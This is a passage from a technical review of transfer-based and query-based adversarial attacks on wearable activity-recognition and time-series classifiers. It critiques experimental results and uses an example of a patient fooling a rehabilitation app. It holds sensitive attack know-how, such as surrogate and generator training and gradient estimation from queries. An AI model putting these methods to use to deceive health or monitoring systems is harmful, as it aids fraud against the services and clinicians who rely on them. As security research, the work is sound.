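To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and a separate 5,900 for each surrogate. The attacker never queried the target. They used six learning methods, including neural networks and random forests, and trained a complex version and a simpler, more strongly regularised version of each. Among the methods with usable gradients, the simpler version always had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attack better. Simpler models also made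 better surrogates on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Gradient alignment between surrogate and target correlated with how close the transferred attack came to the white-box one.

Small perturbations easily fooled random forests that classified images of digits. One tree split the images on whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much harder to fool in a second experiment, on Android malware. The attacker could add at most 30 features to each app, which was very unlikely to affect every tree in the forest, whereas the digit attack altered nearly every pixel. If a fitness band runs a random forest, an attacker who can slightly change every reading is probably closer to the digit case.

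Under the formula, a transferred perturbation can do no better than a white-box one, but only while the straight-line approximation holds. If the target's loss is bumpy, an attack that follows the target's own gradient can get stuck, and a smoother surrogate may lead to a better perturbation. In experiments that tampered with training data, Demontis and colleagues found that some surrogates produced stronger attacks than the white-box method. They cite an earlier case with adversarial examples.

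Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured two similar factors in deep image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The factors were gradient alignment and smoothness, meaning how little a model's gradient changes as the input moves. Against one target, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, attack success correlated at 0.91 with alignment and 0.54 with smoothness. With a budget of 16, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.75. This makes sense because a larger perturbation moves the input further from the point where the two models' gradients agreed, and it keeps working only if those gradients change little along the way. Smoothness also matters for skeleton recognisers.

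Zhang and colleagues found that a surrogate's accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well its perturbations transferred (−0.26 to 0.29 across targets and budgets). Kim and colleagues considered high accuracy essential for their Wi-Fi surrogate. Both can be right, because Zhang and colleagues compared only surrogates that were already reasonably accurate. A poor surrogate may well fail, but the last few points of accuracy probably aren't worth much effort.

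The alignment can be low. The average cosine between two ordinary networks of different architectures was 0.141, although that is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in each image. Attacks from the same surrogate architecture fooled the second network on 42.3% of images at the smallest budget.

These two factors also help explain why adversarially trained surrogates helped Awad and colleagues a lot against robust targets but only a little against ordinary ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training smooths the loss but makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of ordinary models. A little adversarial training therefore improves a surrogate, but a lot makes it worse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that robust image classifiers are sensitive to similar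 regions of an image even when their architectures differ, and that plain PGD transfers well among them.

### Features that predict well and break easily

The best-known explanation for why separately trained networks have aligned gradients comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper argues that data contains patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with the ones people notice. Two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both.

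In their definition, a feature is any function $\varphi$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

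A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each training photograph was perturbed until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled with that wrong class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. This suggests that the perturbations contained patterns useful for classifying ordinary images, and were not just quirks of the first network.

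A stricter version of the experiment addressed the possibility that a little of the visible content might still match the new labels by accident. It gave all examples of a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled photographs. The architectures that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. Their account predicts this result, though five architectures is a small sample.

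This explanation can't be complete, as they acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network packs more features into its layers than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. They say there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

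A perturbation made on a surrogate model doesn't have to point in exactly one direction to fool the target. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that different models share a significant part of it.

These experiments used images, so applying their findings to motion sensors is inference. Suppose a phone in a waist pouch vibrates faintly, and the vibration differs between climbing stairs and level walking. Two networks trained on recordings from that pouch might both learn to use this difference, even if their architectures differ, and a perturbation that imitates the vibration would fool both. If the vibration is absent from wrist recordings, a network trained on them would not learn to use it, and the perturbation would have little effect. If the vibration instead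 accompanies a different activity at the wrist, the perturbation would push that network's output in the wrong direction, like the third input in the linear example.

If this account is right, changing the architecture should weaken an attack less than changing the sensor's position or the dataset. This can be checked against Sah and Ghasemzadeh's measurements of transfer between models, wearers, body positions and datasets. When the surrogate and the target use the same pretrained network, they share most of their learned features. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that attacks on image models came close to white-box strength when the attacker knew only that shared network.

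Some evidence suggests that training a surrogate on data similar to the target's improves alignment but doesn't guarantee transfer. Zhang and colleagues attacked a target trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. A surrogate also trained with Mixup had an alignment of 0.160 with the target, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate, but it fooled the target on only 54.43% of images, compared with 69.25%. They found that Mixup generally makes the loss less smooth on CIFAR-10, which probably outweighed the benefit of better alignment.

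An image surrogate's gradient also contains a part specific to that model. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) cites earlier analysis that found this part mainly at high frequencies. If sensor models behave the same way, slowly varying perturbations might transfer better even when the surrogate and the target share a sampling rate.

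### Smallest-change attacks and targeted attacks

An attack that seeks the smallest possible change stops as soon as the surrogate gives the wrong answer. In the four-number example, suppose the sitting input lies 0.2 below the boundary on both models. The surrogate's absolute weights add up to 1.9, so a budget of about 0.105 is enough to fool it. The same perturbation raises the target's score by only 0.105, a little over half of the 0.2 needed to cross the boundary.

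This probably explains much of the gap in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's results for the support vector classifier, where the Carlini-Wagner attack scored far lower than the basic iterative method. The iterative method uses the whole perturbation budget and keeps raising the loss after the surrogate's label has changed. Demontis and colleagues chose this approach because examples that a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to transfer. Raising the confidence margin $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack has a similar effect but makes the perturbation larger. A low transfer rate for a smallest-change attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

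An untargeted attack on a sitting window works if any other activity's score overtakes the score for sitting, but a targeted attack by the patient who wants sitting to count as walking needs the score for walking to overtake all the others. The surrogate must therefore match the target on both which direction leads out of "sitting" and which activity lies in that direction. Otherwise, the app may label the window "standing", which is wrong but doesn't help the patient.

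In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks made on an ordinary surrogate with a perturbation budget of 8 fooled one target model on 79.9% of images, while targeted attacks succeeded on 39.4%. The gap was smaller with a surrogate trained using two methods that improve smoothness and alignment, where the rates were 98.6% and 85.5%. Raising the budget to 16 increased them to 99.9% and 98.3%.

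Larger image models with many more classes have been harder to attack in this way. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 study by Liu and others, which found that targeted examples rarely kept their chosen label on a new model. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) presented a network trained to produce such perturbations, which reached a targeted transfer success rate of 47.07% between two common architectures. An activity recogniser with six labels has fewer possible wrong answers, which should make the attack somewhat easier.

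### Whether an attacker can predict success

These rates are averages over many inputs, but Katzir and Elovici (2021) object in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that a real attacker often cares about one particular input. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system won't accept an 80% chance of success if failure means arrest. They argue that nobody can predict whether a given example will fool a given target without knowing that target's weights, and that researchers have therefore exaggerated the threat.

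In the first experiment, the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights. The attacker used one network as the surrogate to make 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits, then tried the examples on 100 targets that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and only 2% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. With small photographs and a larger network, the figures were 36% and 23%.

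The next comparison was between two surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights, with matching examples made on each. Matching untargeted examples had the same outcome in 80% of cases, but mostly because both failed to transfer. When examples that fooled no target were left out, agreement fell to 27%. The digit examples had an average success rate of 74% against random forests, and an example's success against the networks was only weakly correlated with its success against the forests (0.24).

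The weakness of these experiments is the choice of attack. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which moves along the decision boundary and produces examples very close to it. As the linear example shows, these are the least likely to transfer. Whether they transfer is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on slight shifts in the target's boundary. An attack that uses its whole budget and succeeds on 99.9% of images leaves very little to predict.

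An attacker can't be certain that an adversarial example will fool an unknown model, but *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit, Elovici and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to improve the odds. The attacker trains several extra surrogates, tries each example on all of them, and uses the examples that fool the most surrogates. In the paper's experiments, this raised the success rate from about 20%, roughly what random choice gives, to nearly the highest rate possible, and in some cases to 100%. The method works best when the attacker can choose among many inputs or perturbations.

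The attacker also risks choosing a poor surrogate. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, found that a transfer attack with a randomly chosen surrogate can do far worse than a query attack, but that a few queries to the target were enough to pick a good surrogate.

The objection is strongest for an attacker who has one attempt and a lot to lose. It doesn't support Katzir and Elovici's conclusion that the threat is small in general. Four hours of sitting contain about 5,600 separate 2.56-second windows, and the patient doesn't need to know which of them will change as long as most do. However, success on one window is not independent of success on the next. In the digit experiment, success rates varied a great deal between images but very little among examples made from the same image. Windows from an afternoon in the same chair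 are much alike, so the attack could easily work on nearly all of them or on almost none.

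## Transfer across models, wearers, body positions and datasets in wearable sensing

The patient's surrogate model may differ from the rehabilitation app's model in its learning method, the people it learned from, the position of its sensor, or its entire dataset. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested all four differences on worn accelerometers in 2020, in what they describe as the first study of its kind. Their expanded 2024 version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, reports the same scores but adds the results for one pair of datasets and changes the definition of success. Their networks were small and their datasets covered between 7 and 30 people, so it makes sense to treat the study as an early baseline.

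### Three datasets and five attacks

| Dataset | People | Activities | Sensor position | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 30 | 6 | Waist | 10,299 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 12 | Chest, right wrist, left ankle | 5,133 |
| Daily Log | 7 | 6 | Wherever the wearers chose | 16,434 |

Daily Log differs from the other datasets because its wearers carried a phone and a watch through their ordinary routines, and nobody filtered the noise from the recordings. Sah and Ghasemzadeh dropped one MHEALTH activity, jumping, because it had too few windows.

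The five attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, its momentum version, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the saliency map attack, which changes only the few input values that most influence the output. The basic iterative method and its momentum version each took 50 steps, with a step size of one fiftieth of the perturbation budget.

The tests between models used a budget of 0.5, and the other tests used 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. A budget of 0.9 allows changes of nearly half the data's full range. If an axis covers −2 g to +2 g, a budget of 0.5 is 1 g, about how much the reading on a phone's vertical axis changes when someone lays the phone flat. A perturbation that large could erase the difference between standing and lying down, so it is doubtful that the altered window still counts as a recording of the original activity.

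Sah and Ghasemzadeh acknowledge part of this problem in the 2024 version. They write that perturbation budgets for sensor signals need further analysis, and that an attacker could fool any good model by sending a signal with the characteristics of the chosen activity. But neither version tests random noise of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of a high score at these budgets comes from the direction of the perturbation rather than its size alone.

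### What the scores count

The 2020 version calculated the success score by dividing by the total number of samples, which was inconsistent with the support vector classifier's score of only 7.57% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the 2024 version, Sah and Ghasemzadeh count a success only when the perturbation changes the target model's predicted label, and they exclude windows that the model already misclassified.

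The scores themselves support the new definition. If the denominator still included every window, the classifier's score could not exceed its clean accuracy of 76.38%, yet it reaches 84.78% under the iterative attack. The two scores make sense together only if they cover just the windows that the classifier first got right. On that basis, the iterative attack cuts the classifier's accuracy from 76.38% to about 12%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack cuts it to about 71%. (These estimates assume that the perturbations don't correct many of the classifier's earlier mistakes.)

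### From one model to another

In the tests of transfer between models, the surrogate was a neural network with two small hidden layers. The attacker changed the 45 summary features directly, and the targeted attacks tried to make the model predict "sitting". The table gives success scores at a budget of 0.5, with the attack on the surrogate itself in the first row.

| Model attacked | UCI, iterative | UCI, iterative, targeted | UCI, Carlini-Wagner | Daily Log, iterative | Daily Log, iterative, targeted |
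|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (surrogate) | 99.81% | 99.32% | 100.00% | 89.41% | 92.29% |
| Support vector classifier | 84.78% | 35.00% | 7.57% | 52.11% | 0.09% |
| Logistic regression | 84.12% | 40.02% | 15.15% | 54.93% | 4.32% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.33% | 27.56% | 7.11% | 51.67% | 4.03% |
| Decision tree | 85.98% | 25.01% | 43.69% | 79.92% | 6.11% |
| Random forest | 89.79% | 41.59% | 30.41% | 55.29% | 4.41% |

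On UCI, the untargeted iterative attack worked about equally well on all five targets. The targeted version succeeded less than half as often. The Carlini-Wagner attack mostly failed, as expected, since it stops at the surrogate's decision boundary. The decision tree was the main exception, because even a very small change can push a feature past one of the tree's thresholds.

Untargeted results on MHEALTH were similar, ranging from 79.73% to 85.58% for the iterative attack. Targeted results varied much more, with logistic regression labelling 72.25% of the perturbed windows "sitting" and the random forest only 5.18%.

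Attacks transferred much less well on Daily Log, and targeted ones hardly at all. In 2020, Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspected that everyday recording and the lack of noise filtering were responsible, but said the reasons remained unclear. By 2024 they were more confident and had added the large number of windows as a cause. Daily Log differs from the other datasets in all of these ways and in its free choice of sensor position, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. If everyday data does make transfer harder, the rehabilitation app could also be harder to attack this way, because its users go about their normal lives too.

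Transfer also depends on the choice of attack. On Daily Log, the single-step attack fooled the support vector classifier on 70.65% of windows, compared with 52.11% for the iterative attack, even though it was weaker on the surrogate (78.05% against 89.41%). This is probably because the single-step attack changes every number by the full budget, while the steps of an iterative attack can cancel one another out. Plots in the 2024 version fit this explanation, since the iterative examples stay much closer to the original signal at large budgets. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute this to the small limit on each step, but fifty steps in the same direction would still use the whole budget.

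The fall from 99.81% to 84.78% may not be due only to the attacker lacking the target's weights. The first figure is for the neural network and the second is for the support vector classifier, which might also have resisted a direct attack. Measuring the effect of lacking the weights would require attacking the same target with and without them.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, using a method that adapts FGSM to such models. The direct attack had a success rate of 86.01%, almost the same as the iterative attack transferred from the neural network. The nearest-neighbour model was also a good surrogate, as its adversarial examples fooled the neural network on 77.35% of windows. For the decision tree, the transferred attack did better than the direct one.

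The transfer scores between models all come from a single large perturbation budget, so they don't show how well a subtler attack would transfer. A later Wi-Fi study, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025), found that transfer between models trained on the same data was close to zero at the smallest budget and rose with the budget.

### From one wearer to another

For the remaining tests, Sah and Ghasemzadeh switched from summary features to raw windows and used the same small convolutional architecture for both surrogate and target. To test transfer between wearers, they randomly split the people in each dataset into two groups and trained one network on each group. They then computed adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other.

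This is fairly close to the situation of a patient who trains a surrogate on their own recordings, because the app's model has probably never seen that patient's data. The target networks were less accurate on clean windows from the surrogate's group than on those from their own group. Accuracy fell from 85.58% to 62.43% on UCI, from 99.72% to 81.37% on MHEALTH, and from 86.05% to 34.09% on Daily Log.

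Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI and MHEALTH but less well on Daily Log. Targeted attacks were unsuccessful on all three datasets, and their success rate on Daily Log was 0% at every budget. The MHEALTH test is the most relevant to the patient because its target class was "walking", and targeted transfer was low at every budget in that test.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that individual differences between people greatly affect targeted transfer. That may well be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect, because it differed from the tests between models in the wearers, the type of input and the type of network. Two convolutional networks trained separately on the same people would have provided a control. The groups were also small, with five people on each side for MHEALTH and three against four for Daily Log, so one person who moved unusually could have greatly affected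 the result.

### From one body position to another

MHEALTH's wearers had identical accelerometers on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, so the effect of position can be tested with the same people and hardware. The table shows the range of scores across all five attacks and four budgets, with "sitting" as the chosen label for targeted attacks. The second column is the target's accuracy on clean windows from the surrogate's position.

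| Surrogate to target | Target's accuracy on the surrogate's windows | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest to left ankle | 18.75% | 0% to 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist to chest | 23.58% | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| Left ankle to right wrist | 19.89% | Up to 98% | About 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain these results by the distance between sensors. In their account, attacks transfer between the wrist and the chest because the two are close together, while the ankle is far from both. This fits the targeted scores but not the untargeted ones, since the ankle and the wrist are about as far apart as two sensors can be, yet the untargeted score for that pair was 98%.

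Their account of transfer from ankle to wrist is inconsistent. They report high untargeted transfer, but shortly afterwards they group this pair with chest to ankle and say that transfer was low. Both statements can be true only if the second refers to targeted attacks, as the wording of their conclusions suggests. They also describe the same chest-to-ankle scores of 0% to 40% as poor in the 2020 version and fairly good in the 2024 version.

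A more serious problem is that the attacker in this study computes adversarial examples from the surrogate's own data, so the chest model in the wrist-to-chest test received altered wrist recordings. It classified only 23.58% of those recordings correctly before they were altered. The success score leaves out windows the target already got wrong, so the untargeted score of more than 90% covers less than a quarter of the windows. The chest model classifies 99.17% of real chest windows correctly, and nobody tested how well a perturbation made for the wrist would work on those.

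A patient with a chest sensor would add the perturbation to chest readings. Someone who can replace the whole chest signal with an altered wrist recording doesn't need an adversarial example, because they could send a real recording of someone walking. The experiment shows that models trained on different positions can share weaknesses, but not that a patient could train a surrogate on wrist data and use it to fool a chest-worn device.

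### From one dataset to another

An attacker who relies on a public dataset faces all these differences at once, plus differences in hardware and data processing. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested three pairs of datasets. The table shows untargeted scores for the single-step attack, first on the surrogate and then on the target.

| Budget | UCI to MHEALTH | Daily Log to UCI | MHEALTH to Daily Log |
|---|---|---|---|
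| 0.1 | 74.09% → 0.11% | 69.53% → 11.80% | 64.58% → 24.35% |
| 0.25 | 84.15% → 0.85% | 91.92% → 27.88% | 83.33% → 30.84% |
| 0.5 | 87.65% → 11.96% | 94.42% → 51.20% | 90.30% → 30.60% |
| 0.9 | 89.74% → 36.15% | 90.84% → 82.52% | 92.54% → 31.25% |

When transferred from UCI to MHEALTH, an attack that fools the surrogate on about three quarters of windows at the smallest budget almost never fools the target. Even at a budget of 0.5, its score falls from 87.65% on the surrogate to 11.96% on the target. On the target, none of the five attacks scores above 0.19% at the smallest budget, and the Carlini-Wagner attack stays at 0.03% at every budget because its perturbations don't depend on the budget.

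The other two pairs don't fit the study's general conclusion that transfer between datasets is very low. From Daily Log to UCI, the single-step attack reaches 82.52% at the largest budget. The Daily Log surrogate was trained on data from devices in many positions, which may have helped, though the study didn't test this.

The 2020 version left out the scores from MHEALTH to Daily Log and described them as very similar to those from UCI to MHEALTH. But the 2024 version includes them, and at a budget of 0.1 the score is 24.35% from MHEALTH to Daily Log and 0.11% from UCI to MHEALTH. The MHEALTH to Daily Log scores also hardly rise between budgets of 0.25 and 0.9. It seems more likely that about 30% of the counted windows were easy to tip into another label, and that the attack had little effect on the rest, than that the perturbation pushed windows steadily towards a shared decision boundary.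 In that case, a budget more than three times as large should have changed the labels of many more windows.

These scores should be read with the same caution as those for body position, because the target again received altered windows from the surrogate's dataset. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also don't say which of MHEALTH's three sensors they used.

Targeted attacks scored 0% for two of the pairs with every method and budget. From Daily Log to UCI, the best targeted score was 11.70%, which the iterative attack reached at the smallest budget. Its score fell to 4.17% at the largest budget, while on the surrogate it rose from 52.24% to 97.02%. An attack that steers windows towards "sitting" should benefit from a larger budget, so the falling score on the target suggests that small changes moved some windows into "sitting" by accident and larger changes moved them out again.

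Some of the zero success rates are weak evidence about transfer because the attack had already failed on the surrogate. In the transfer test from UCI to MHEALTH at a budget of 0.5, the targeted single-step attack fooled the surrogate on only 1.02% of windows. In newer experiments on MHEALTH, *STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026) likewise reports that targeted single-step attacks succeeded only 6.00% of the time when the attacker had the model's weights, compared with 88.60% for PGD. The zeros for the iterative attack are more informative, because at a budget of 0.5 it fooled the UCI surrogate on 99.02% of windows and the MHEALTH model on none.

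### Shared accuracy as a predictor

Sah and Ghasemzadeh propose predicting these results from how accurately each target classifies the surrogate's clean test windows. They report that this accuracy was directly proportional to the success of targeted iterative attacks, and attribute the relationship to the fragile features that models learn from similar data.

Shared accuracy separates the easiest cases for transfer from the hardest. Models trained on the same dataset have high shared accuracy and some targeted transfer, while models trained on different datasets have little or none of either. Weak transfer between datasets may therefore be part of a wider problem in activity recognition. The survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) cites a finding that ordinary recognition accuracy can drop by 42.4% when recording conditions change.

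However, the rule does not hold within each type of transfer. The three pairs of body positions had nearly the same shared accuracy, between 18.75% and 23.58%, but their best targeted scores were almost 0%, 80% and about 0%. The two groups of MHEALTH wearers had a shared accuracy of 81.37%, yet targeted transfer was low.

The tests between models on MHEALTH show the opposite pattern. All five targets were trained on the same dataset as the surrogate, so their shared accuracy equals their ordinary test accuracy.

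| Target (MHEALTH) | Test accuracy | Targeted iterative score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.39% | 5.18% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.07% | 26.48% |
| Decision tree | 92.22% | 18.94% |
| Support vector classifier | 90.46% | 31.46% |
| Logistic regression | 89.90% | 72.25% |

The most accurate target model was the hardest to fool, and the least accurate was the easiest. This is not too surprising, because two models can make the same predictions on clean windows but respond quite differently to small changes in them. Gradient alignment directly compares those responses. Zhang and colleagues found that it predicted transfer between image models much better than the surrogate's accuracy did, but the wearables study didn't measure it.

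An attacker who can query the app could still use shared accuracy as a rough check, by submitting some clean recordings and counting how many the app labels correctly. A very low result would be a good reason to look for better training data, but a high one would be little evidence that a patient who needs the label "walking" could get it.

### Newer work on worn sensors

In the closest recent comparison, *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues (2025) trained one network on all of MHEALTH's sensors, including gyroscopes, magnetometers and a heart monitor, and attacked one sensor at a time. An earlier study, *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, describes how this could happen in practice, with an attacker who hacks the ankle sensor but has no access to the ones on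 the chest and wrist.

With full access to the network, Kurniawan and colleagues made it predict their chosen label in 96.46% of attempts. Perturbations computed for one sensor succeeded 28% to 42% of the time when applied to another sensor of the same type, and about 3% of the time when applied to a different type. Between accelerometers, for example, perturbations made for the chest worked on the wrist in 34.2% of cases, while a direct attack on the wrist accelerometer worked in 99.50%.

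This experiment avoids one weakness of the earlier study by using the same network before and after the move, so the drop in success comes from changing the sensor, not the model. The result suggests that a perturbation keeps roughly a third of its targeted success when it moves to the same kind of sensor elsewhere on the body. That is well above the near-zero scores from chest to ankle and well below the 80% from wrist to chest.

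But it isn't a transfer attack in the usual sense, because the attacker had the target's weights. A separately trained target would probably reduce success further. The budget was also very large. It was 0.6 on data that runs from 0 to 1, which allowed changes of up to 60% of the full range, compared with 45% at the largest budget in the earlier study.

The success rate also depends on the target label. In the newer experiments, direct attacks that aimed for "climbing stairs" succeeded every time, while those that aimed for "walking", "sitting" and "lying down", the hardest labels to reach, succeeded in 87% to 92% of cases. Sah and Ghasemzadeh could hardly have seen this difference because they used "sitting" for nearly all their targeted tests.

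Kurniawan and colleagues also found that most of the perturbation lay below 5 Hz, the range of ordinary human movement. Such slow changes should remain intact even if the surrogate and target use different sampling rates, though the researchers didn't test this.

Other recent work on motion sensors addresses different problems. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) studies attackers who tamper with the training data so that a hidden trigger later produces a wrong label. *WearGuard* (2025) presents a defence against four standard attacks.

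Nobody appears to have repeated the four transfer tests with current models. The 29 datasets and 16 architectures that Burzer and colleagues prepared would make this fairly easy. A better version would add each perturbation to the target's own windows, use budgets closer to ordinary sensor noise, and compare every score with the score under random noise of the same size.

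## Surrogates and queries against other time-series classifiers

Activity recognition is a type of time-series classification, in which a model labels a sequence of measurements such as a heartbeat, an engine's noise or a hand gesture. Researchers have attacked many more datasets outside wearable sensing, and some have tried both surrogates and query attacks on the same targets, whereas Sah and Ghasemzadeh's accelerometer experiments used only surrogates.

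### Transfer across 85 datasets

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest test, on the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard benchmark collection. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They then gave the same altered test series to a fully convolutional network (FCN). The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

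| Attack | ResNet (white-box) | FCN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| Iterative | 56.89% | 42.8% |

Most of the damage carried over from ResNet to FCN. But the iterative attack did 13.7 points more damage than the single-step attack on ResNet and only 4.6 points more on FCN, so about two thirds of the extra damage depended on details of ResNet.

These conditions were close to ideal for the attacker. Both networks learned from the same training series, so the surrogate could easily pick up the same fragile patterns as the target. The architectures are also similar. Both come from the same 2017 paper, use filters that span 8, 5 and 3 time steps, and average their features over time before choosing a label. The experiment shows that a perturbation can survive a modest change of architecture, but the attack could do much worse if the attacker had other data or the target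 had a quite different design. In the accelerometer tests, perturbations from a surrogate trained on a different dataset sometimes barely transferred at a budget of 0.1.

Series length also affects how hard a dataset is to attack. One of the hardest datasets has only 24 readings per series, and in an example from it both attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues expected this, because a short series gives the attacker fewer numbers to change. An accelerometer window of 384 numbers is too long to have this protection.

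### Training a student and a generator

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi attacked classifiers of single-channel time series by training one network as a surrogate on the target's outputs and another to generate perturbations. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2020) extended the method to series with several channels, such as the three axes of an accelerometer.

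The attacks targeted two classifiers on 18 datasets, a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new series the label of the most similar training series. It measures similarity by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two series. The classifier therefore recognises the same gesture at different speeds, but it has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

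The surrogate, called the student, gets round this because the attacker can compute its gradients. In the black-box version, the student learns only from the labels that the target returns. In the white-box version, it also learns from probabilities, as in distillation. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't produce probabilities, so Harford and colleagues constructed them from the distance $d_c$ to the closest training series of each class $c$:

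$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}.$$

The closest class gets the highest probability, so the label never changes.

Next, the attacker trains the generator $g$. It receives a series $x$ and the gradient of the student's output for the chosen label $t$, and it returns an altered series $\hat{x}$. Its training loss balances two aims:

$$\beta\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2 \;+\; \big\|f'(\hat{x}) - r(f'(x),t)\big\|_2^2.$$

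The first term keeps the altered series close to the original. In the second, $f'$ is the student and $r$ rewrites the student's probabilities so that the chosen label has the highest one. It sets that label's value to 1.5 times the current maximum, then rescales all the values to sum to one. If the student gives three labels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the attacker wants the third, the values become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and then 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 after rescaling. The other two labels keep their order, so the generator doesn't need to change it.

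The attacker's data came from each dataset's official test set, which was not used to train the target. The table shows the number of successful adversarial examples for two motion datasets and the totals across all 18 datasets, summed from the published counts.

| Target and attack | UWave gestures | BasicMotions | All 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, black-box | 34 | 2 | 1,015 |
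| Nearest neighbour, white-box | 52 | 3 | 858 |
| FCN, black-box | 11 | 4 | 245 |
| FCN, white-box | 166 | 14 | 3,018 |

Against the nearest-neighbour classifier, the white-box attack's extra information made no clear difference. The black-box total is higher mainly because of one dataset of handwritten digits, and a statistical test on the paired counts found no significant difference. Both attacks had to use a student model, so even the white-box attack lacked the target's own gradients.

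The FCN results are more informative because the white-box generator learned directly from the FCN. The black-box attack produced only about 8% as many successes as the white-box attack. The wearables study lacked this same-target comparison. However, some of the gap must come from perturbation size, because Harford and colleagues set no fixed perturbation budget and the white-box generator made much larger changes. On UWave, its mean squared change was 0.249, compared with 0.016 for the black-box attack, so a typical reading moved about four times as far.

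It isn't clear how to turn the counts into success rates. The method splits each test set into two halves, but the white-box FCN attack has 223 successes on one dataset with 300 test series, more than one half could contain. The attacks also targeted only one label per dataset. When Harford and colleagues chose a different label for a small heart-rhythm dataset, the white-box FCN attack's successes rose from 1 to 13.

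The black-box results may understate what an attacker could achieve with a better student, since every student was a LeNet-5, a small, old convolutional network. BasicMotions also provides little data, as half of its test set is only 20 series. A practical advantage for an attacker is that the trained generator can alter a new series almost immediately, without searching for a perturbation or querying the target. Harford and colleagues consider the generator light enough for portable devices.

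### Estimating a gradient from the target's scores

A query attack needs no student. If the target returns a score for every label, the attacker can nudge one number in the input, see how the scores change, and estimate that entry of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x+h e_i)-J(x-h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $h$ is a small step, $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker computes the loss $J$ from the returned scores. Each gradient entry takes two queries, so a complete gradient for a 384-number accelerometer window takes 768 queries. An iterative attack needs many gradients.

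Faster methods nudge every number at once in a random direction $u$, multiply the resulting change by $u$, and average over many directions. NES, SPSA and AutoZOOM, all developed for other kinds of data, work this way and differ mainly in how they choose $u$.

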